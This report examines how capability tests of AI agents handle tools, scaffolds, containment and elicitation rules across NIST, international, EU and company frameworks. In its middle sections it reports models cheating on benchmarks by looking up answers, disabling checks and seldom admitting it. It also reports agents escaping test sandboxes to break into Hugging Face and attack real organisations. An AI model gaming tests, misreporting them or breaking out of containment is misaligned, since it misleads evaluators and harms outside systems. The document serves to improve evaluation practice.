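| Question and answer with tools | Questions, plus relevant software | Biology questions with bioinformatics tools |
| Computer environment | A command line, code interpreters and a text editor | Breaking into a remote server |
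| Human interaction | Conversation, sometimes with tools as well | An expert posing as a malicious user |
| Physical environment | Physical equipment, or a person who follows its advice | Guiding a laboratory procedure |
| Simulated environment | A simulation of the real setting | A virtual-reality laboratory |

NIST notes that testing with tools may better indicate how a system performs under realistic conditions. In biology, it suggests the specialist software that a person would use for the same work. The appendix is a survey of methods and does not set a minimum environment for each threat. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had asked for more in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, which recommended that the AI Safety Institute consider assessing both a model's absolute capabilities and those it has with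 particular scaffolds and tools.

NIST is more specific about threat actors, giving three examples outside government for chemical and biological weapons: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can assess each one's ability to build tools for the model, fine-tune it on private data, steal its weights or get round its safeguards. A tester who knows these abilities and the actor's time and money has most of what they need to decide which setups to try. NIST expects the government to help with threat profiles because the government has information about real actors that companies lack.

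The draft also says that a model's poor performance on one necessary step can strongly indicate that it will fail at the whole task. Failure at a much easier task can also be evidence of low risk. NIST warns that testing models on easier tasks is often of little use in chemistry and biology, where the best models had matched human experts on many simpler tasks by January 2025.

For tests of chemical and biological risk, the draft concentrates on general-purpose models that assist people and leaves specialised biological models to other methods. This division may not work in practice, because general-purpose models might be able to build specialist tools. In October 2026 AISI published an experiment on whether coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, an attacker with such an agent may be able to get a tool even if its developers restrict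 access to it. Testers who leave the tool out because they assume the attacker couldn't obtain it would then be testing a weaker setup than the attacker could have.

### NIST AI 800-2: guidance on benchmarks

CAISI released the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary best practice for evaluating language models and agents on benchmarks that a computer can run and score. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at companies and outside evaluators, and adoption is voluntary.

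The draft is about measurement in general, so it applies to tests of customer-service agents as much as to hacking tests. It covers elicitation under the name "performance optimisation". The International Network recommends that people testing agents read it on scaffold design, reliability and sandboxes (the isolated environments in which agents run). In July 2026 the network still linked to the initial public draft, which suggests that NIST had not finished a final version.

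NIST AI 800-2 does not cover tests in which people work with a model. CAISI said in January that it expected to write voluntary guidelines for further types of evaluation, and on 24 November it asked for comments on another draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses "SI", the US government's new abbreviation for AI, and calls CAISI "CAISSI". Uplift studies compare what people achieve with and without a model's help, so the tools available to the participants matter as well as those available to the model.

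### The international document

The best-practice document of July 2026 has the widest backing of any of this guidance. It comes from a network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members wrote it to help third-party evaluators, and it is not binding.

The International Network's document covers only automated tests in which a model answers questions. It excludes agentic evaluations, including tests of tool use and long tasks. The network says many of its practices also apply to agents, but that agents raise additional problems. Its members had experienced those problems in a 2025 joint exercise on testing agents. The network expects automated question-and-answer tests to be among the first that new evaluators run, which is a reasonable ground for starting with them.

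The document also defines elicitation more loosely than a claim that a model lacks a capability would require. Elicitation "does not always mean trying to assess the upper-bound of capabilities", only bringing out abilities to the level relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure. For example, a company choosing a chatbot needs to know how it performs in ordinary use, and a score obtained after a month of tuning would mislead the company. For an evaluator assessing misuse, the relevant level is whatever the threat actor could reach, so the definition allows a demanding test but leaves the evaluator to decide whether one is necessary.

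Some of the advice would improve any capability test. Evaluators should record each change to a setup, the reason for it and its effect, and state whether safeguards were on. They should always score different models by the same criteria, but may vary the prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

The network also warns that a model may perform worse because of how its host runs it, for example if the host reduces the precision of the model's weights to save money. Overall scores may not reveal the problem, and evaluators should compare their early results with the developer's published ones. The warning is relevant to AISI's tests of open-weight models, because those models ran on services other than the developers' own.

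For agents, the network refers evaluators to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2 and METR's example protocol. Evaluators who want government guidance on equipping an agent for a dangerous-capability test therefore have to rely largely on American drafts and a protocol that a non-profit wrote in 2024.

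## What limits the tools that testers can safely and fairly give?

A tester who followed all of this guidance would still have to withhold some tools. With open internet access, an agent may look up the answers to the test or interfere with real computers. Testers cannot get other tools, such as a government's private hacking software, and release dates limit how long they can run an agent.

### Looking up the answers

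In late 2025 CAISI searched its old test transcripts for cheating. An AI tool flagged suspicious runs, and people checked each apparent case of successful cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice. The definition applies whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule, since the score is misleading either way.

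| Benchmark | What the models did | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag tasks) | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (known software flaws) | Crashed the target server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

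The true rates may be higher, because the tool can miss cases. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, but none guessed correctly.

Cheating undermined the results far more when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated so often that its estimated time horizon, here the length of task it completes half the time, depended on how METR treated those runs. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data on several informative long tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

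METR normally counts cheating as failure. That is sensible for scoring a benchmark, but it is weak evidence that a model can't do the task, because a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly. Testers learn more if they close the loophole and run the task again.

Testers can't rely on a model to tell them about a shortcut. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat some of the time. When asked about their cheating, models described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes.

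When a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, leaked answers are a less dangerous source of error than cutting off the internet. Leaked answers raise the score, so at worst the developer adds safeguards that the model doesn't need. Cutting off the internet can lower the score and make a capable model look safe. It also rules out some online research that an attacker would do. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents mostly used the internet to install software packages, and that in hacking tests they also read documentation. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, but in hacking tests it lets agents install packages and visit approved sites.

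Offline copies of packages and manuals can replace much of this access, but not searches for things the tester did not foresee, such as the documentation for an unusual program that the agent finds halfway through an attack.

CAISI also wants benchmark developers to specify which affordances a model should have and which rules its instructions should contain. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts. Rules can also be too strict. CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench used to forbid looking up "any additional information" about a flaw, although human researchers often download the source code of the program they are studying. The new rules allow that but still forbid searching for ready-made exploits.

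Testers can't easily tell how much of the benefit of web access comes from leaked answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent scored 15.4% without web search and 24.8% with it on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. With search, it scored 20.8% on the 77 questions where it found no pages linked to benchmarks or exam sites, so they estimate that leaks inflated its overall score with search by about 4 points.

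That estimate assumes the 77 questions were as hard as the rest, and with so few questions the standard error is more than 4 points. A better method is to block the leaking sites and ask the same questions again. Scale AI did this with Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, and scores fell by about 15%, according to CAISI's *Background* to its work on cheating.

### When agents reach real systems

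On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking one of its internal hacking tests had left their test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the models obtained information there that helped them with the test, so the break-in was a form of cheating.

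OpenAI immediately paused its leading models in research systems where they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It now requires stronger sandboxes for work that runs model-written code. It has also added controls that isolate riskier work from the internet and is reducing standing privileges, the permissions a system holds even when it doesn't need them. Four weeks after the disclosure, a significant number of workloads were still on hold.

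UK AISI had a similar problem in a test where it had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations, though AISI has found no resulting harm. OpenAI (2026), whose model took 2 of those actions, adds that the instructions identified the networks agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet.

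UK AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI is also building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

At the security company Irregular, an error connected a supposedly sealed test to the internet, and in a few runs models attacked a real website that they mistook for part of the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says such events occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Irregular still argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and scenarios without it are less realistic. Its chief executive argued the same to TNW (2026), which noted that Irregular has an interest in the debate. But some other security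 experts also think that sealing models off may hide what they can do, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

### Does containment lower the score?

An agent may fail because it can't install a program that any attacker would have. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites studies in which tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks. Testers can easily mistake a blocked download for one of these errors.

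Monitoring can also cut a run short. OpenAI staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Irregular found that most monitoring tools flag the attacks that the model is supposed to carry out in a hacking test. False alarms are therefore likely in these tests, and a run cut short by one is a spurious failure.

However, the strongest models can do very well under tight containment. OpenAI required its strictest controls for all work with Astra from August, and on 1 September it reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. If that test ran under the new controls, containment can't have lowered the score. Containment matters more for a model that scores just below a threshold, because a missing package could change the result.

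A tester can measure the effect by running the same model on the same tasks with the same token budget, once in a sealed environment and once with monitored internet access. The difference between the scores has two parts:

s_open − s_sealed = u + c,

where u is the gain from legitimate use of the internet and c is the gain from leaked answers. Only u is a cost of containment. If the tasks are private and their solutions have never been online, c should be close to zero and the difference gives u directly.

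The experiment needs many runs. With 100 runs in each setup and a success rate of about 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points if the runs are independent, so a loss of 4 points could easily go unnoticed. Using the same tasks in both setups helps. The US institute has made broadly similar comparisons before. Its biology tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet included versions with tools removed (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

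The open half of the experiment may be too dangerous to run with a model that might attack real systems. The tester could instead record every connection the sandbox blocks, supply the legitimate resources offline and run the task again. If the score doesn't rise, containment probably wasn't limiting it, although an agent that knows it is offline may never try to connect.

Testers can also simulate the systems around a test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a version of its hacking test with decoy infrastructure that a model could attack instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The models might act differently if they believed the systems were real. AISI could not establish when its own agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

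### Tools that testers cannot supply

Testers can't provide some tools and systems because they don't have them. CSIS lists classified networks, advanced laboratories and military systems among the settings that safe tests can't fully reproduce. The table shows what testers can use instead.

| Missing affordance | Substitute | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| A defended company network | A simulated network | Real defenders, and weaknesses that nobody thought to simulate |
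| A biology laboratory | Written plans, or a person who follows the model's advice | Whether a written plan works in practice, or how a more skilled person would do |
| Restricted biology software | Public software for similar work | What the restricted version would add |
| A state's private tools and data | A wider safety margin | Whether the margin is wide enough |

Simulated networks can be made more realistic. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes plans for ranges with varied operating systems and defensive software, because capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly. In 2026, the simulated network The Last Ones still had no active defenders, but this matters little for a claim that a model is unable to carry out an attack.

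In biology, written tests used in place of laboratory work can overstate or understate the danger. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as people with only the internet. In a separate trial of 153 people in a real laboratory, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multi-stage task. A tester with only the written results would probably have overestimated the danger from novices. The same written test could underestimate the danger from an expert team that already has a laboratory and specialist software, because it omits the tools the team would combine with the model.

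A state's private tools are the hardest to replace in testing, because a tester who has never seen them can't estimate what they add. Developers can exclude states from the inability claim and rely on other safeguards against them. Government institutes are better placed than developers to run tests that account for these tools, and CSIS recommends that CAISI work with the defence and energy departments and national laboratories on tests for specific actors. The results would probably have to stay secret.

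People can fill smaller gaps in an agent's tools. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for a few long tests in real settings, where a person may step in when an obstacle is unrelated to the ability under test. In their first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials.

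Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such help makes it harder to separate what the agent did from what the person did. This matters less in tests for misuse, because a criminal would also help an agent that got stuck. The tester's help makes these tests more realistic, as long as it requires no more skill than the threat actor has. But when a test is meant to show what a model could do alone, every intervention leaves a step untested.

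### Time and money

Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on at least two models. More computers allow more runs at once, but they don't shorten each run, because its steps have to happen in order. A tester with a three-day deadline therefore can't observe what an agent would do if an attacker let it work for a month. Testers can use shorter tasks instead, but these don't show whether the agent would stay on track for that long.

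Testing can be made safer without using much of the token budget. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. If the total is fixed, adding this monitoring would cut the model's share by a sixth, or about a quarter of a doubling. At the earlier illustrative gain of three points per doubling, the score would fall by less than one point.

The time people spend checking results is harder to reduce. Transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, according to Kapoor and colleagues, and even automated analysis may miss important errors. UK AISI warns that pressure to work quickly may leave outside evaluators too little time for the checks needed for a high-confidence result.

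Long tests are also expensive to repeat. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on the app, only $25 of it on development and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it. They say an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form computers can run, cost about $20,000. Few testers could afford to repeat a test at that price as many times as a negative finding requires.

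When time is short, testers can build on an earlier assessment. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, which it had already evaluated, partly because there had been no "risk-critical changes to affordances". METR still measured the new model's time horizon, at between 75 and 350 minutes. Building on earlier work saves effort when the changes are small, but if the first assessment left out an important tool, the later ones have the same gap.

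## How precisely do the rules specify tool access?

Testers who leave out a tool, cut a run short or rely on an old result may or may not be breaking a rule, depending on its wording. A rule on tool access is checkable if an outsider with the test records can tell whether the testers followed it. Such a rule would have to settle eight things:

1. Which tools the model gets, and with what permissions.
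2. Whose scaffold it runs in.
3. Which threat actor sets the standard.
4. How many tokens and attempts it gets.
5. Which version of the model testers use, and with which safeguards.
6. When testers may stop trying to raise the score.
7. What they must record.
8. What triggers a new test when tools improve.

If a rule omits one of these, a developer can follow the rule and still report a score well below what an attacker would get. In AISI's hacking tests, for example, the token budget alone made a large difference to the score.

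### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed rules come from the European Union. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this.

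The Code is voluntary. The European Commission describes it as guidance that adds no obligations to those in the Act, and companies can show compliance by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all of it and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they follow the Code, so its wording still matters. Following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

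Appendix 3 of the chapter, on model evaluations, requires signatories to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", with techniques that minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging. Examples include changing the model's scaffold, tools, rate limits and inference compute. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of the field, beyond best practice, so the standard rises as methods improve.

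Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios. They must also match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. Expected use includes products the signatory is planning or considering. It also includes products already built on similar models, if the signatory knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

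An outsider could check the expected-use requirement fairly easily. If a company sells a coding agent with a command line and a browser, a test in a chat window clearly does not meet it. Companies might prefer not to know what others have built on similar models, but the Code requires them to monitor their models after release, and its suggested methods include watching software repositories and public forums.

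The misuse requirement is harder to check, because signatories write the risk scenarios themselves. A company whose only biology scenario involves a lone novice could justify a simple setup, while one that considers a funded team of scientists would need specialist software and a large token budget. A regulator could still object to the novice-only scenario, since the Code's definition of weapons risk includes increasing the impact of an attack as well as making attacks easier for novices.

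Evaluation teams must have enough computing budget for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They also need engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code gives a figure only for time, not for tokens or attempts. It suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, whereas Irregular usually gets 48 to 72 hours.

By the time a model goes on the EU market, the signatory must normally give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must describe how the company elicited the model's capabilities and what access and resources its evaluators had. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a broken tool spoiled 10% of the runs, five random samples would include none of the spoiled runs 59% of the time. The AI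 Office can ask for more samples, and companies must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years.

The report must also explain the company's safety margin, which has to account for possible under-elicitation. This is the margin M from the inability argument. Like OpenAI's frameworks, the Code does not specify how large the margin should be or how to set it.

A signatory must update the report if something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk, such as "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" or developments that make the original evaluations less valid. If the signatory itself is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

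A company must provide updates on its most capable models every six months, unless the models' capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged. A company could arguably use this exception when only other people's scaffolds have improved. It would still have to respond to such improvements, but it would have no fixed date for checking for them.

During development, signatories can use lighter tests that don't have to follow Appendix 3. A weak scaffold in one of these tests could delay the discovery of a dangerous capability, although the signatory must still do a full assessment before release.

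### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order a company to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if those are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

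The Commission can also evaluate models itself. Under an implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex, it may request as much access as the company's own employees have, without constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. If it doubted the result of a failed test, it could repeat the test with better tools instead of arguing about whether the company's tools were good enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their risk obligations. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. The questions covered protection against model theft, the access given to outside evaluators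 and monitoring after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

Security incidents have since drawn much of the attention. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments. These cases may lead developers to restrict internet access during tests, even though Appendix 3 pushes them to supply the tools attackers would have.

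Uuk also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups warn that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

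### Six sets of rules compared

The table applies the eight-item test to OpenAI's April 2025 framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's framework and 2025 safety paper, AISI's elicitation protocol, NIST's two drafts on testing and the EU Code. "Specified" means an outsider with the test records could check compliance. "Judgement" means the document addresses the item but leaves testers to decide what is enough. "Absent" means the document does not address the item.

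| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | AISI | NIST | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Judgement | Absent | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Specified |
| Scaffold | Specified | Absent | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Specified |
| Threat actor | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement |
| Tokens and attempts | Absent | Absent | Absent | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement |
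| Model version | Specified | Absent | Absent | Absent | Judgement | Specified |
| When to stop | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Absent | Judgement | Judgement |
| Records | Judgement | Judgement | Absent | Judgement | Judgement | Specified |
| Retest trigger | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Absent | Judgement | Specified |

Only seven of the 48 entries are "specified", and five of those are in the EU Code. Some of the seven are close calls. OpenAI's scaffold rule counts as "specified" because a critic could point to a better scaffold, although proving it better for a particular model would take an experiment. The EU Code's entries for tools and scaffolds are "specified" because of its expected-use requirement, and would be "judgement" if based on its misuse requirement alone.

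NIST's drafts discuss all eight items but let developers use other methods, so none of the items is binding. Anthropic describes a well-funded team in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, but does not make that team the standard for its tests.

None of the six specifies a threat actor, a token budget or a stopping point. Testers can't work out how many tokens an attacker could afford until they have decided who the attacker is, and without a budget they can't say when they have tested enough. METR's guidelines include a stopping rule, but none of the six has adopted it.

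A company's practice can be more thorough than its policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' practices with Appendix 3. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in some weapons tests. Anthropic's current policy requires neither. Signing the EU Code may add requirements that a company's own framework lacks, at least for models it offers in Europe. However, the full Model Reports go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

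### A study of twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies in December 2025. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. For each company and criterion, the researchers gave a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

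Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

The part closest to elicitation, which covers monitoring a model and comparing the results with thresholds set in advance, falls under risk treatment. The median for risk treatment was 21% and the combined best was 54%, but these figures also cover safeguards, so they are only a rough guide to how well companies specify elicitation. Risk analysis, which includes setting the thresholds, had a median of 17% and a combined best of 39%.

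Stelling and colleagues scored whether the documents contained commitments, and caution that the scores may not reflect the quality of those commitments or what companies do. The scoring also involved subjective judgement. Anthropic's 34% is out of date because the company has since rewritten its policy.

Consistent with the table, the study found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. Stelling and colleagues think that this flexibility may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but that it limits what outsiders can assess before a risk materialises. Some commitments had also weakened over time without clear justification.

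### The industry's own account

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, presents its members' perspective in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes three common approaches. Developers compare a new model with older ones, test it for a skill that attackers usually lack, or simulate a large part of an attack.

When developers test whether a model lacks a skill, the Forum recommends basing the amount of elicitation on what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. If the model is only a modest improvement on an earlier one, the Forum suggests that developers may be able to estimate the gains from elicitation using past tests. Such estimates save work but can mislead, as the differences between models in Starace's GAIA experiment showed.

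The Forum accepts that better tools can make a failed test out of date. Developers can leave a buffer for this or treat the result as valid for a limited time. They "may specify" when to reassess, so a developer that sets no date has not departed from the wording.

The Forum also points out that attackers could combine two models, such as one good at ideas and one good at carrying them out. Testing each model alone would miss what they can do together. A rule on tools should therefore count other models as tools, as the EU Code does in its list of risk sources.

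### Should the rules name tools?

The main argument for loose wording is that tools change faster than rules. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so a list of tools from July 2025 could remain in force until mid-2027. Specific numbers also become outdated, as METR's 2024 advice on budgets did once newer agents could make use of more tokens. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its 1% rule.

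A fixed list can also encourage companies to supply only the listed tools. An unsuitable tool on the list might lower the model's score, and the list may exclude better methods. The Frontier Model Forum argues that any method that rigorously connects evidence to a safety conclusion may be equally valid.

These are good arguments against lists of tools and fixed token limits, but they are much weaker against rules on procedure and records, which don't go out of date when a better tool appears. A rule can require testers to compare several scaffolds without naming any, and to record what they tried. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) requires light tests before a developer gives a model new tools, and a full assessment whenever its affordances change materially. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators' records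 to include the settings they discarded.

Legal incentives are another reason to set a minimum standard. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can violate a precise rule in more ways than a vague one, so the threat of a fine may encourage vague promises. The EU Code reduces this problem because all signatories follow the same text.

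Procedural rules have drawbacks. Testers can follow the steps badly, for instance by comparing two poor scaffolds. Keeping records takes time, and the International Network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should prioritise. A full account of the best setup could also help attackers, so testers may have to share some of it only with a regulator. But a record at least lets outsiders see which scaffolds the testers compared, which they couldn't do if the rules required only "appropriate" elicitation and no record.

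### A sample clause

This illustrative clause covers all eight items without naming a tool or a token limit:

> 1. Before testing, the developer will name the threat actor for each capability threshold and state the actor's skills, money and time.
> 2. Testers will try every kind of tool that this actor could obtain and that might help with the task, including other AI models. They will also try the tools in any product planned for the model.
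> 3. Testers will compare at least two scaffolds, including the best public one they can find for similar tasks, and report the highest score.
> 4. The model will have as many tokens and attempts as the actor could afford. If testers use fewer, they will estimate how much this lowered the score and add that amount back.
> 5. Testers will use the most capable version planned for release, with as few safeguards as possible.
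> 6. Testers will make changes that address the most common causes of failure. They may stop when the score would stay below the threshold even after another gain as large as the upper end of the last gain's 95% confidence interval.
> 7. The developer will record every setup tried, including the model version, tools, permissions, scaffold, budget, attempts and score. It will list any tool withheld and explain why.
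> 8. The developer will retest before giving the model a new kind of tool or a larger budget, and at least every six months. It will also retest if a new public tool or scaffold raises a similar model's score by more than the gap between the tested model's score and the threshold.

The stopping rule in point 6 depends on how close the score is to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20% and a new scaffold raises the score on 100 tasks from 8% to 10%, because the model solves six new tasks and fails four that it solved before. The gain is 2 points, with a standard error of about 3.2, so the upper end of the interval is about 8 points. Another gain of 8 points would take the score to 18%, which is below the threshold, so the testers may stop. If the same changes had raised the score from 13% to 15%, another 8 points would take it to 23%, and the testers would have to continue.

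The rule is harder to meet with only 50 tasks. If the model solves three tasks it had failed and fails two it had solved, its score again rises from 8% to 10%. But the upper end of the interval for the gain is almost 11 points, so the testers could not stop. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to use larger test sets.

Hacking tests would have a manageable cost. At AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of 100 tasks in each of two scaffolds would cost about $10,000, excluding staff time.

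The clause still lets the developer choose the threat actor, and the developer could pick a weak one to make the test easier to pass. But it would have to put that choice in writing before it knew the score, and outsiders with access to the record could challenge the choice.

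## Who checks that the requirement was met?

Few people outside a developer see the full records of its capability tests. Most have to rely on the system card, a report that the developer publishes with a model and that includes safety test results. The cards for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 each include a claim that a model had not reached some capability threshold, but they differ in the details that readers can check.

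### o3 and hacking

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The system card for o3 and o4-mini was the first under version 2 of the company's Preparedness Framework, which had just introduced the rule on using the best available scaffolds. The card reports that neither model reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI describes the tools fairly well. The models worked on a machine running Kali Linux with common hacking programs, and a scaffold let them run commands. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each of more than 100 capture-the-flag tasks and reported the share a model would solve at least once in 12 tries. For o3, that share was 59% on the professional-level tasks.

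OpenAI also built two simulated networks. The models attacked each one with only a goal and a login key, then with a rough plan, and then with part of the code for a solution. No model got through either network without the code. On the harder network OpenAI made 30 attempts in each setup, and 30 failures make it unlikely that o3's true success rate there was above about 10%. But a model that succeeds 9% of the time would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through at least once in 12 attempts.

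OpenAI doesn't give a token or time limit for these runs. It also doesn't say how many scaffolds it compared, so a reader can't tell whether it used the best one available. It left web browsing out of the capture-the-flag results because the models could look up the answers. On a biology test that had never appeared online, browsing improved o3's score by 7% but didn't improve o4-mini's.

OpenAI published a low score for o4-mini on part of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, even though the cause was the model's failure to follow the required answer format. OpenAI wrote that further elicitation might help. Under METR's guidelines, this formatting failure would probably count as spurious, and testers would have to fix it. In July 2025 OpenAI replaced all its SWE-Lancer results after correcting several faults in the benchmark and removing the need for an internet connection,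 which had made scores vary.

Outside testers saw earlier versions of the models as well as the final ones. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) found that o3 solved none of its four hard hacking challenges. METR spent 15 days on its tests and received some of OpenAI's internal results. According to OpenAI's summary, METR thought tests of a finished model could support only limited assurances, and that stronger assurances might have to account for known elicitation gaps.

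### GPT-5.6 and self-improvement

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three High in biology and cybersecurity but below High in AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High in AI self-improvement if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would.

OpenAI used five tests, most of them new.

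| Test | Task | Setup that OpenAI describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find 41 real bugs that took OpenAI researchers hours or days | None beyond the task | Tools, time limit, attempts |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips | Development environment, reference materials and tests | Time limit, attempts |
| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model | One H100 graphics processor | Time limit, attempts |
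| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing small model through further training | One H100, internet access, stored datasets, five hours | Attempts |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Data, computing power, up to three submissions with feedback | Amount of computing power, time limit |

OpenAI also shows how scores change with reasoning effort, which helps readers see whether a model was still improving at the highest setting. On PostTrainBench Lite, models at higher settings sometimes focused too narrowly on the evaluation and did worse.

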